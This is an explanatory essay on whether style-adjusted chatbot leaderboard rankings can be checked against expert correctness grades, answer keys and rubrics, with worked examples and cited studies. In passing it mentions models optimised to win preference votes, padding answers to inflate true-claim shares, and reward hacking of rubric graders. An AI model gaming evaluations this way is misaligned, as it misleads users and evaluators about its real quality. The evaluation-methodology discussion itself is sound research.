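# Using expert correctness grades to test style-adjusted chatbot rankings

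## Why a style-adjusted ranking needs an outside check

A chatbot leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by the quality of their answers. The best-known one, Arena, began as Chatbot Arena under the research group LMSYS and ranks models using visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The models' names appear only after this choice, which is called a *preference vote*. The prompt, the two answers and the vote make up a *battle*.

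Visitors can vote in a battle without checking any facts, so they may reward an answer for being long, tidy or confident. Some publishers now correct their rankings statistically for length and formatting. This correction can change which model comes first, but collecting more votes will not show whether the new order is better. One alternative is to pay experts in the subject to grade whether the answers are correct. Because that is expensive, it is worth first working out exactly what can't be learned from the votes.

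### From votes to scores

Leaderboards of this kind turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical tool for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. Each chatbot has one number, its strength β, and the chance that Model A beats Model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and two models of equal strength each get a 50% chance of winning. The publisher estimates the strengths by running a logistic regression on all the battles at once, which finds the β values that make the observed votes most probable. Two models that never met can still be compared through their results against common opponents. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven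 LLM Evaluation* (2026), and it reweights battles so that a model gains nothing from appearing more often.

Publishers usually multiply β by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and centre the scores on a round number such as 1,000. On that scale a lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of the votes between the two models. The order that results is the *raw ranking*. (Arena uses "raw rank" for something else: Arena means by it a model's position when the table shows no ties.)

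### Taking style out of the score

In 2024 the group behind Chatbot Arena added style to the regression. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* keeps the Bradley-Terry model and puts extra terms inside the brackets:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δf)

Here f is a style feature, either the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or its number of headers, bold passages or lists. Δf is the difference between the two answers on that feature, and γ_f is its coefficient, which the regression estimates from the votes at the same time as the models' strengths. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so 20 extra tokens count as a third when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, and as about a fiftieth when they have 500 and 520. It then rescales every feature so that one unit is one standard deviation. The *adjusted ranking* orders the models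 by the β values from this second fit, which describe how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Style adjustment can change a model's rank substantially. In LMSYS's table, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A recent case is closer to the decision a publisher faces. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked visitors at a conference and online to vote between the results. NVIDIA's version of the model, included for reference, led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161. After style adjustment the two were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095 respectively. The researchers note that Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, so most visitors see it first.

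The coefficients vary a good deal from one set of votes to another:

| Style feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer, by this measure, has about 1.28 times the odds of winning, which turns an even contest into 56 to 44. The RSI Arena estimates are imprecise because they rest on about 800 votes in the first round and 1,100 in the second, and the interval for length in the first round includes zero. γ also depends on the particular models, prompts and voters, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed measure of human taste. The August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the company returned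 its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there than in chat.

A style-adjusted ranking also depends on which style features are included. When Arena later added emoji and tone of voice, Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. There is no single adjusted ranking, so anyone who commissions a check should decide in advance which one to test.

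### Two models that change places

In a hypothetical example, Model A is terse and answers 84% of prompts correctly, while Model B writes long answers with headers and bullet points and answers 78% correctly.

Voters prefer B in 55% of the battles between the two. That gives B a lead of 0.20 in β, or 35 points, so the raw ranking puts B first. The regression estimates γ from the battles of every model on the board. If it attributes an advantage of 0.35 to B's answers usually being longer and more heavily formatted, then subtracting that advantage leaves B behind by 0.15, or 26 points, and the adjusted ranking puts A first.

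LMSYS explained its method with a similar pair, a terse model with good substance and a flowery one without, and in its example LMSYS assumed that the terse model was better. A publisher can't assume this when ranking real models. It can count the votes, tokens and bullet points, but it doesn't know the 84% and 78% figures, which determine whether the swap was an improvement.

### What the style coefficient picks up

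γ measures only an association. Long answers may win because voters like length, or because longer answers more often contain the missing step, exception or worked example that the user needed. A little algebra shows why the regression cannot separate these two explanations.

Take length as the only style feature. Let b be the voters' taste for length as such, and let c be the real quality that comes with each extra unit of length. Write α for a model's quality at a given length. The quantity inside σ is then

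(α_A − α_B) + c·Δ + b·Δ = (α_A − α_B) + (b + c)·Δ

The votes determine only the sum b + c, which the regression estimates as γ. If γ is 0.25, at least three cases fit the votes equally well. If b is 0.25 and c is zero, the adjustment removes only bias. If b is zero and c is 0.25, it removes only quality, and a model loses credit for explaining its answers. If b is 0.50 and c is −0.25, longer answers are worse but voters favor them anyway, and the adjustment removes too little of the bias.

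LMSYS acknowledged this, calling its analysis "still observational" and noting that on a reasoning question, a written-out chain of steps may make an answer both longer and better. Others who use the method give the same warning. For example, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) write in *What Wins a Vote?* that the adjusted β "should not be read as pure skill".

There is evidence for more than one of the three cases. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer, but Bradley-Terry preference was negatively associated with the parts of the scoring guide that bear on patient safety. Voters seem to have rewarded length that brought them no benefit. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), by contrast, researchers deliberately generated outputs of different quality, and the longer output in a pair was the better one 99.3% of the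 time. Adjusting for length there would remove much of the quality difference that the adjustment was supposed to reveal. The researchers then generated new outputs with length targets that reversed the length difference and had returning annotators judge the pairs again, but they still could not separate length bias from substantive quality.

The adjusted ratings also remain correlated with answer length. Across the ten agent-trained models in RSI Arena, the correlation with median answer length was 0.78 for the raw rating and 0.72 for the adjusted rating. Some bias may have survived the adjustment, or the models that wrote more may simply have been better. Several of the lowest-rated models often gave very short answers, some of which may well have been inadequate. The ratings are consistent with either explanation.

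### Why votes cannot settle it

Testing whether the adjusted model predicts new votes better can show only that style correlates with votes, which everybody already agrees on. Collecting more votes narrows the interval around γ but does not separate it into b and c.

An experiment would give stronger evidence of whether padding affects votes. If researchers padded answers at random and the padded ones won more often, the padding would be the cause. In 2024, LMSYS named randomised trials as its next step. Such a trial would still not show how much of the length of ordinary answers is padding, which is what one needs to know about Model B.

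Checking the adjusted ranking against a second ranking can also go wrong, as the best-known precedent for style adjustment shows. AlpacaEval was an automatic benchmark that used a version of GPT-4 in place of human voters to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4's choices were strongly biased toward longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. They then fitted a regression with a term for the length difference and set that term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. After this adjustment, the same instructions moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

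This is decent evidence about the automatic judge, because the model being judged stayed the same and only its instructions changed (though an instruction to add detail can add useful detail). The paper also argued that length control made AlpacaEval agree more closely with Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but this is not the main problem with the argument.

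Chatbot Arena is itself a ranking from votes. Dubois and colleagues called it a "silver standard" whose voters may attend to surface features at the expense of things like factuality. If those voters overrate length, a perfect correction could move AlpacaEval further from Arena and lower the correlation. The correlation would be expected to rise if the automatic judge had a stronger bias toward length than the voters and the correction reduced it to their level. That is a good result for a cheap substitute for human votes, which is what Dubois and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't show whether the voters' own preference for length is a mistake. LMSYS later cited the work as a precedent when it adjusted Arena. Using the correlation to justify that adjustment is circular, because the correlation measures agreement with the raw votes that the adjustment is meant to correct.

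A check on Arena's ranking can easily be circular. Since July 2026, Arena has offered AutoEvals. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), these rank models with reward models (programs that predict which answer people will prefer) based on millions of Arena users' preferences. Agreement between an AutoEvals ranking and Arena's would not be independent confirmation, because both are based on Arena users' preferences.

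### What counts as an outside check

Psychologists who study hiring have dealt with this kind of problem for decades. To find out whether an aptitude test picks good workers, an employer needs a measure of good work to compare it with. Psychologists call that measure a *criterion*, an external standard for judging a test or, here, a ranking. *AutoMetrics* (2025) notes that human labels are the most common criterion in research on language technology. Using human labels is fine when they are independent of what is being tested, but preference votes are not, because both the raw and the adjusted ranking come from them.

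A *correctness grade* is a better candidate. It is an expert's judgment of whether an answer, or a claim in it, is factually and technically right, regardless of whether the expert likes it. Experts can also cast preference votes. *MedArena* (2026) collected such votes from clinicians and still added length, headers, lists, bold text and citations to its Bradley-Terry model, much as LMSYS had done for votes from the general public. Asking experts which answer they prefer would therefore reproduce the original problem and cost more.

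Even a well-chosen criterion can suffer from what the hiring literature calls *criterion contamination*, in which something irrelevant influences the criterion. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's work more generously after seeing the employee's high test score, which makes the test appear to predict performance. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant influence also correlates with the predictor being tested.

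Style bias in the expert grades is a serious danger for this check, because the two rankings differ only in how they treat style. Model A is wrong on 16% of prompts and Model B on 22%. If B's polished prose leads the experts to miss 30% of its errors, while they catch all of A's, B's measured accuracy will be 84.6%, above A's 84%. The study would then wrongly endorse the raw ranking. Graders who mark down long answers would bias the result toward the style-adjusted ranking.

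*Criterion deficiency* is the opposite fault, in which the criterion leaves out something that matters. Correctness leaves out clarity, relevance and tone. Model B's headers may help a hurried reader find the right paragraph, and an answer can be correct without addressing the question. A ranking can therefore be a good guide to which chatbot people will find useful and still disagree with the grades. The National Research Council borrows the psychologist Robert Thorndike's idea of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal, which every practical measure only approximates. For a chatbot, that goal would include everything a user could reasonably want. SIOP advises using several criteria where possible. A publisher who has only correctness grades can conclude that one ranking follows correctness more closely, but not that it is the better ranking.

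The study must find out whether Model A or Model B is correct more often. If A is correct 84% of the time and B 78%, the adjusted ranking has them in the right order on correctness. If the figures were reversed, the adjustment would have moved the less accurate model above the more accurate one, but the votes and style counts could look exactly the same.

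## When questions with known answers can replace experts

Before hiring experts to find out whether Model A or Model B is right more often, a publisher can ask both models questions whose answers it already knows. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and many benchmarks come with an *answer key*. Grading against a key is cheap. A program that compares only a model's final number with the number in the key ignores headers, bold text and length, so style can't affect the grade. The publisher can then see whether the raw or the adjusted ranking is closer to the ranking by accuracy. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison, one with language models as the voters and the other with votes from the French public.

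### Language models as voters

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five well-known benchmarks. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that each model had to write out an answer, and they left out questions that make no sense without options. A judge model then saw two answers to the same question, without the answer key, and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy under each benchmark's usual grading rules.

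| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions from many subjects | 492 | 12 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level problems | 126 | 10 | 8.9% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 1,318 | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 4,583 | 13 | 7.7% |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 500 | 11 | 20% |

The judge in these results was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A random ranking would get about half of the pairs wrong. The Spearman correlation was above 0.9 on the first four benchmarks. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

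SimpleQA was the exception, and its questions were also the hardest for the judge, gpt-oss-20b, which can answer only 4.9% of them. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell to about 9% when OpenAI's stronger o3 was the judge, and rose to 42%, not much better than chance, when Microsoft's phi-4 was. Visitors to a public leaderboard may be in a similar position to the weaker judges when they ask about something they don't know.

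In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the vote. The others involved a *discordant prompt*, one that only one of the two models answered correctly. The comparisons without a discordant prompt still helped rank the models. When Remeli and Hardt kept only those, the ranking put about 84% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 90% when they used all the comparisons.

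Part of the reason is a fault they call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then continues, repeating itself or inventing new questions. They took 500 pairs of answers without echo and added it to one answer at a time. The judge, o3, preferred the first answer in 65% of the original pairs, compared with 29% when the first answer contained the echo and 81% when the second did. They found no clear effect on discordant prompts, though they had only 108 of them.

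Echo also appeared in 98% of the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and in none from GPT-4o. Answers with echo were more likely to be wrong. A judge that penalizes echo will therefore tend to favor the more accurate models, even when both answers it compares are correct. Because a preference unrelated to the correctness of a particular answer can still improve a ranking by correctness, removing a bias from the votes through style adjustment doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking.

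Remeli and Hardt then applied LMSYS's style adjustment, with the same four features. The adjusted ranking matched accuracy on MMLU-Pro somewhat better, and the gains elsewhere were minor at best. There was little room for improvement, since the raw ranking had only four of the 66 pairs among the 12 models in the wrong order.

This study doesn't show that a public leaderboard can do without style adjustment. Its voters were language models prompted to pick the correct answer, while Arena's visitors pick whichever answer they think is better. Every question had a verifiable answer, and Remeli and Hardt say it is still unknown whether the result holds for open-ended prompts. They also didn't test models optimised to win comparisons. I expect style to mislead most with such models, and developers who want a high place on a leaderboard have a reason to build them.

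The models also differed widely in ability. Their accuracy on SimpleQA ranged from 4.4% to 53.8%, whereas Models A and B in the running example differ by six points.

### French votes against seven benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,293 human votes from Compar:IA, a French government leaderboard, to produce two adjusted rankings. The first adjusts for formatting, which covers bold text, lists, headers, code blocks and emoji. The second also adjusts for length, vocabulary variety, readability and sentence structure. This full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

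They then compared the rankings with seven measures of capability that don't depend on votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmark results. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the rankings and each measure, using only the models that appear in both.

| Capability measure | Models | Raw | Formatting-adjusted | Fully adjusted | Formatting-adjusted minus raw (95% interval) |
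|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
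| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

The formatting-adjusted ranking has a lower correlation than the raw one in all seven rows, but this is only weak evidence against the adjustment. Every interval for the difference includes zero, although the FrontierMath interval barely does, and the seven results are not independent because every row uses the same votes and many of the same models. The full adjustment lowered the correlation on six measures and raised it on Aider Polyglot, and the intervals for these changes also all include zero.

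More models would narrow the intervals, but other problems would remain. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Neither model was among the 38 matched to the Epoch index, so the largest comparison cannot test two of the rank changes a publisher would most want to check.

The benchmarks also cover different tasks from the prompts people sent. A rough keyword classifier put 44,870 battles under explanation, 12,587 under writing, 9,749 under code and 1,472 under mathematics. About a third of battles fitted no category, and nobody has validated the classifier on these data. A model can explain French inheritance law correctly without being good at FrontierMath. Style adjustment could therefore bring the ranking closer to one based on correctness on people's prompts while moving it further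 from the benchmark rankings.

The adjustment could also make the ranking less accurate, even if it removes a real bias. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. If more capable models also use more formatting, the raw ranking may track capability partly because voters like formatting, much as the dislike of echo helped Remeli and Hardt's judge. These results don't settle whether the adjustment is justified, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

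### What an answer key leaves out

Many prompts that people send to chatbots have no answer that anyone could write down in advance. A request for advice on a difficult letter, for example, has many good answers, and some bad ones that contain false statements about the law. An answer key also can't anticipate a user's second message, because it often depends on the chatbot's first answer. About 11% of the Compar:IA votes came after the user had written at least two messages.

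These gaps may occur where style matters most. In the Compar:IA data, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 39% higher odds of winning on requests for advice and 35% higher odds on summaries. The estimate for mathematics was 16%, and its interval included zero. The differences between tasks are imprecise, and the association was also fairly strong, at 28%, for code, which a program can often test. Still, a publisher who checks the adjustment only on mathematics could miss the prompts where it has the largest effect.

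Even when a question has an answer key, the grade usually covers only the final answer. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. The blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the benchmark is limited to problems whose answer is an integer or another easily described expression, because these are easy to grade.

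An answer key that covers only the final answer is particularly weak when the dispute is about length. Suppose Models A and B both give the correct drug dose, and B adds four paragraphs on side effects. Both models get the same grade whether those paragraphs are accurate, useless or dangerously wrong. The style adjustment discounts this extra text, but the key doesn't cover it.

### Errors in expert-written keys

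Experts have to write the answer key for hard questions, and they make mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

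Errors can also occur in the grading program or the problem statement, not just the stored answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one earlier correction of each kind to the hardest group of problems. When Epoch AI regraded the problem affected by the grading program error, only versions of GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 gained a point. A faulty question doesn't lower the score of a model that couldn't have solved it anyway.

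Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields, has had similar trouble. The research organisation FutureHouse checked 321 of its chemistry and biology questions, using a literature-search program and outside specialists. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), estimated in *Humanity's Last Exam* that experts disagree with a smaller share of the answers, 15.4%.

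The organisers probably made this worse by keeping only questions that leading models failed, since a model that answers correctly will "fail" a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models fail all of these and a fifth of the other 95. The filter then keeps 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Reviewers had limited scope to catch the faulty ones, since the rules did not require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

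The largest audit is by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so fewer than 1,143 answer keys were wrong. The seven models they tested scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher on the revised text-only questions than on the originals, but the models stayed in the same order. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, reports that scores also rose after FrontierMath was corrected, while the ranking stayed broadly the same.

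A formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) helps to explain why an order can survive so many errors. The paper applies it to human graders, but it works equally well for a key:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Here θ is a model's true accuracy and r is its measured accuracy. The key marks a share s of the model's correct answers as correct, and a share α of its wrong ones. If s and α are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is

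r_A − r_B = (s − α)(θ_A − θ_B)

With s at 0.90 and α at 0.02 for both models, Model A's measured accuracy is 75.9% instead of 84%, and Model B's is 70.6% instead of 78%. Both scores are far too low, but the gap shrinks only from 6 points to 5.3, and A stays ahead. In the earlier example, where polished prose swayed the experts, α was higher for B than for A, which reversed the order.

Errors in an answer key can also lower some models' scores more than others. In the *HLE-Verified* results, Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points from the corrections and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap behind Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 5.1 points to 2.4. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. A publisher therefore needs to check the key before ranking two models that are only a few points apart.

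Reviewing the questions that almost every model gets wrong is a quick way to look for errors in the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. On one high-school exam, the review found wrong keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions. This method won't catch a wrong key that matches a common mistake by the models. If language models help to audit the key, as they did for FrontierMath and *HLE-Verified*, human experts should make the final decision, because otherwise the models in the ranking may influence the key that grades them.

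### Choosing keys, experts or both

The choice between an answer key and expert graders is best made prompt by prompt. A key is enough if two specialists, working separately and before seeing any model's answer, would write the same short answer, and that answer is all the user needed. All other prompts should go to experts, including those where the final answer is checkable but a mistake in the explanation could do harm.

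An answer key can replace experts if almost all of a leaderboard's prompts have answers that can be checked against it, as in mathematics with numerical answers. The models whose ranks change after style adjustment must all have answered the same questions, in the free-form style that voters see. The publisher should also find out whether any developer has had access to the key. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it.

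A general leaderboard needs both expert grades and questions with known answers. Code and mathematics made up only about 8% of the Compar:IA battles, so experts will have to grade the answers to most prompts, even if some requests for explanation have short factual answers. Experts should also grade answers to some of the prompts that have an answer key, without seeing the key or knowing which prompts have one. If they accept more of Model B's wrong answers than Model A's, their other grades may favor B too.

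## Deciding what the experts are asked to judge

Asking experts only "Is this answer correct?" is too vague. One expert might fail a long answer for a single wrong date, while another might pass it because the main advice is sound. Which standard they use can change which model ranks higher.

A study can ask its experts to state a preference after checking the facts, judge the answer as a whole, count errors weighted by severity, grade each claim, or score the answer against a list of requirements, known as a *rubric*. Some of these methods favor short answers and others favor long ones, so a careless choice can bring back the influence of length that the study was meant to avoid.

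### A preference after fact-checking

Here the expert reads the prompt and both answers, looks up anything doubtful and picks the better answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used this method to check the votes of the site's visitors. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their experts were Berkeley graduate students, who did not see the models' names. The students were told to check the facts carefully, using a search engine or other outside sources, and took 3 to 5 minutes per battle on average.

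| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Visitor and Expert 1 agree | Visitor and Expert 2 agree | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the visitors' votes were of decent quality. They thought the experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts have no true answer, and that visitors disagreed with experts more often because visitors missed factual errors.

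These rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most battles whoever was judging. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors preferred it 81.2% of the time and Expert 1 did 89.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random with those frequencies would agree in about 75% of battles, ignoring ties, which is slightly more than the 72.8% observed. By the same rough calculation, the other five pairs agreed more often than chance, but only by about 4 to 12 percentage points. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well votes would separate two closely matched models such as A and B.

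It also contains no correctness grades. The experts gave preferences, which can depend on clear headings just as visitors' votes can.

Surge AI, a company that sells expert annotation, later criticized Arena's votes and reported that it disagreed with 52% of a set of 500 votes. In one of its examples, the winning answer wrongly claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI did not explain how it got the 52% figure, so readers can't tell how many of the other disagreements were about facts.

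### Verdicts, error counts and claims

For a *whole-answer verdict*, the expert works out what a correct answer requires, checks one answer at a time and marks it correct or incorrect. The results are easy to use because they give the percentage of prompts each model answers correctly. Under a strict rule, any false statement makes the answer incorrect, which favors models that say little. Under a more lenient rule, only errors that matter make an answer incorrect, but then someone has to define which errors matter.

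For a *severity-weighted error count*, the expert marks every error, rates how serious it is and adds up the ratings. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) gave lawyers and finance professionals a scale that would suit this purpose. It assigns 1 to 3 points to a minor slip or tangent, 4 to 7 to a significant error such as a wrong fact, and 8 to 10 to an error that makes the answer invalid or harmful. The professionals chose a severity level before a number, which was meant to make their weights more consistent. An error count handles a dangerous mistake better than a strict verdict does, but a model can get a perfect score by writing nothing.

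Grading each claim separately gives credit for the parts of an answer that are right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the best-known version of this method, using biographies written by the chatbots of the time:

1. They asked each model for a biography of each of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages.
2. A language model split each biography into short sentences containing one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the result.
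3. Other annotators set aside irrelevant claims and marked each remaining claim as supported or not supported by Wikipedia.
4. The score for a biography was the share of its relevant claims that Wikipedia supported, and a model's score was the average over the biographies it wrote.

ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to judge, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In the third step, some of the irrelevant claims depended on an earlier false one. For example, if a biography credits a scientist with a prize she never won, the details of the ceremony need not count as further errors.

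Min and colleagues say the score assumes there is no room for debate about whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Medical advice often doesn't, since a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong date and medical sources can conflict.

The score also depends on how finely someone splits the answer. "Born in Lyon in 1950" can be one claim or two, so the same splitting rule has to apply to every model. Fine splitting also takes a lot of work. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 155 words and 35 claims, and at that rate a 500-word answer would contain more than 100 claims.

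### How length gets back into the grades

Suppose a short answer makes 4 claims, of which 1 is false, and a long answer makes 12, of which 2 are false.

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1 | 2 | Short |
| Share of claims that are true | 75% | 83% | Long |
| Strict whole-answer verdict | Incorrect | Incorrect | Neither |

Even if the experts agreed about every claim, the study would still produce three different results. Severity weights could change the result again. If the short answer loses 8 points for a dangerous dose, and the long answer loses 1 point for each of two wrong dates, the long answer wins because its total penalty is 2 points rather than 8.

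A model can also raise its share of true claims by padding. If it adds 8 true but useless claims to the short answer, the share rises from 75% to 92%, even though the original error remains. But padding can also add errors. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were much less accurate than those near the beginning.

A strict verdict penalizes length for the opposite reason. If each claim has a probability p of being false, independently of the others, an answer with n claims passes with probability

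P(no false claims) = (1 − p)^n

When p is 5%, an answer with 4 claims passes 81% of the time and an answer with 12 claims passes 54% of the time. The model that writes the longer answers is just as reliable per claim, but it has more chances to make a mistake.

This could decide whether Model A or Model B comes out ahead. Suppose that A's answers always make 4 claims and B's always make 12, and that the 84% and 78% correct in the running example come from a strict verdict. By the formula, about 4.3% of A's claims and 2.0% of B's are false. A study using the strict verdict would therefore support the adjusted ranking, which puts A first, while one using the share of true claims would support the raw ranking, which puts B first.

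Neither study would have made a mistake. Someone who needs one fact cares how likely that fact is to be true, while someone following a set of instructions needs every one to be right. The publisher has to choose a measure that suits its users before seeing which ranking the results support.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain or avoid. An expert writes the list in advance, and a grader then marks each item as met or not met. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses this design for conversations about health. Physicians wrote the items for each conversation and gave each one a value between −10 and 10 points, excluding zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring rule as

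score = Σ w_j z_j / (sum of all positive w_j)

where w_j is the number of points for item j, and z_j is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure medicine. A physician might give 10 points for saying that ibuprofen can weaken the medicine, 6 for advising the user to ask a pharmacist and 4 for mentioning a suitable alternative painkiller, and take away 8 for saying that the combination is always safe. An answer with the warning and the alternative gets 14 of the 20 available points, or 70%. If it also states the wrong maximum dose of ibuprofen, it still gets 70%, because no item mentions the dose.

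A rubric can therefore miss any error that its writer did not expect, and long answers have more room for such errors. A rubric score may also measure more than correctness. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that HealthBench's rubric items also cover matters such as avoiding jargon, following instructions and completeness. A publisher who borrows such a rubric should score the factual items separately.

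Experts in other fields have since written similar rubrics. Akyürek and colleagues at the annotation company Scale AI collected 19,356 items for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Each item had to cover a single point, contain everything needed to grade it and be clear enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met it. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the items. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes newer sets, including LexRubric, with 12,337 items on Chinese law, and BIGFINANCEBENCH, with 15,656 on financial research. *ProfBench* (2025) is much smaller, with 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, and reports that each task takes a long time and that suitable professionals are hard to recruit.

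The rule of one point per item prevents a common grading mistake, which is marking an item as met when the answer satisfies only part of it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined cases where a language model marked an item as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of these cases, the item had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. Human graders in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

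Rubrics mainly reward coverage, and good experts don't necessarily cover everything on the list. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 rubric items for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met only 10 of the 30 items on average. The result was similar on OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional, where physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). The physicians may have left out things that patients needed, or they may have answered the question and stopped. Neither score shows that they made more factual errors.

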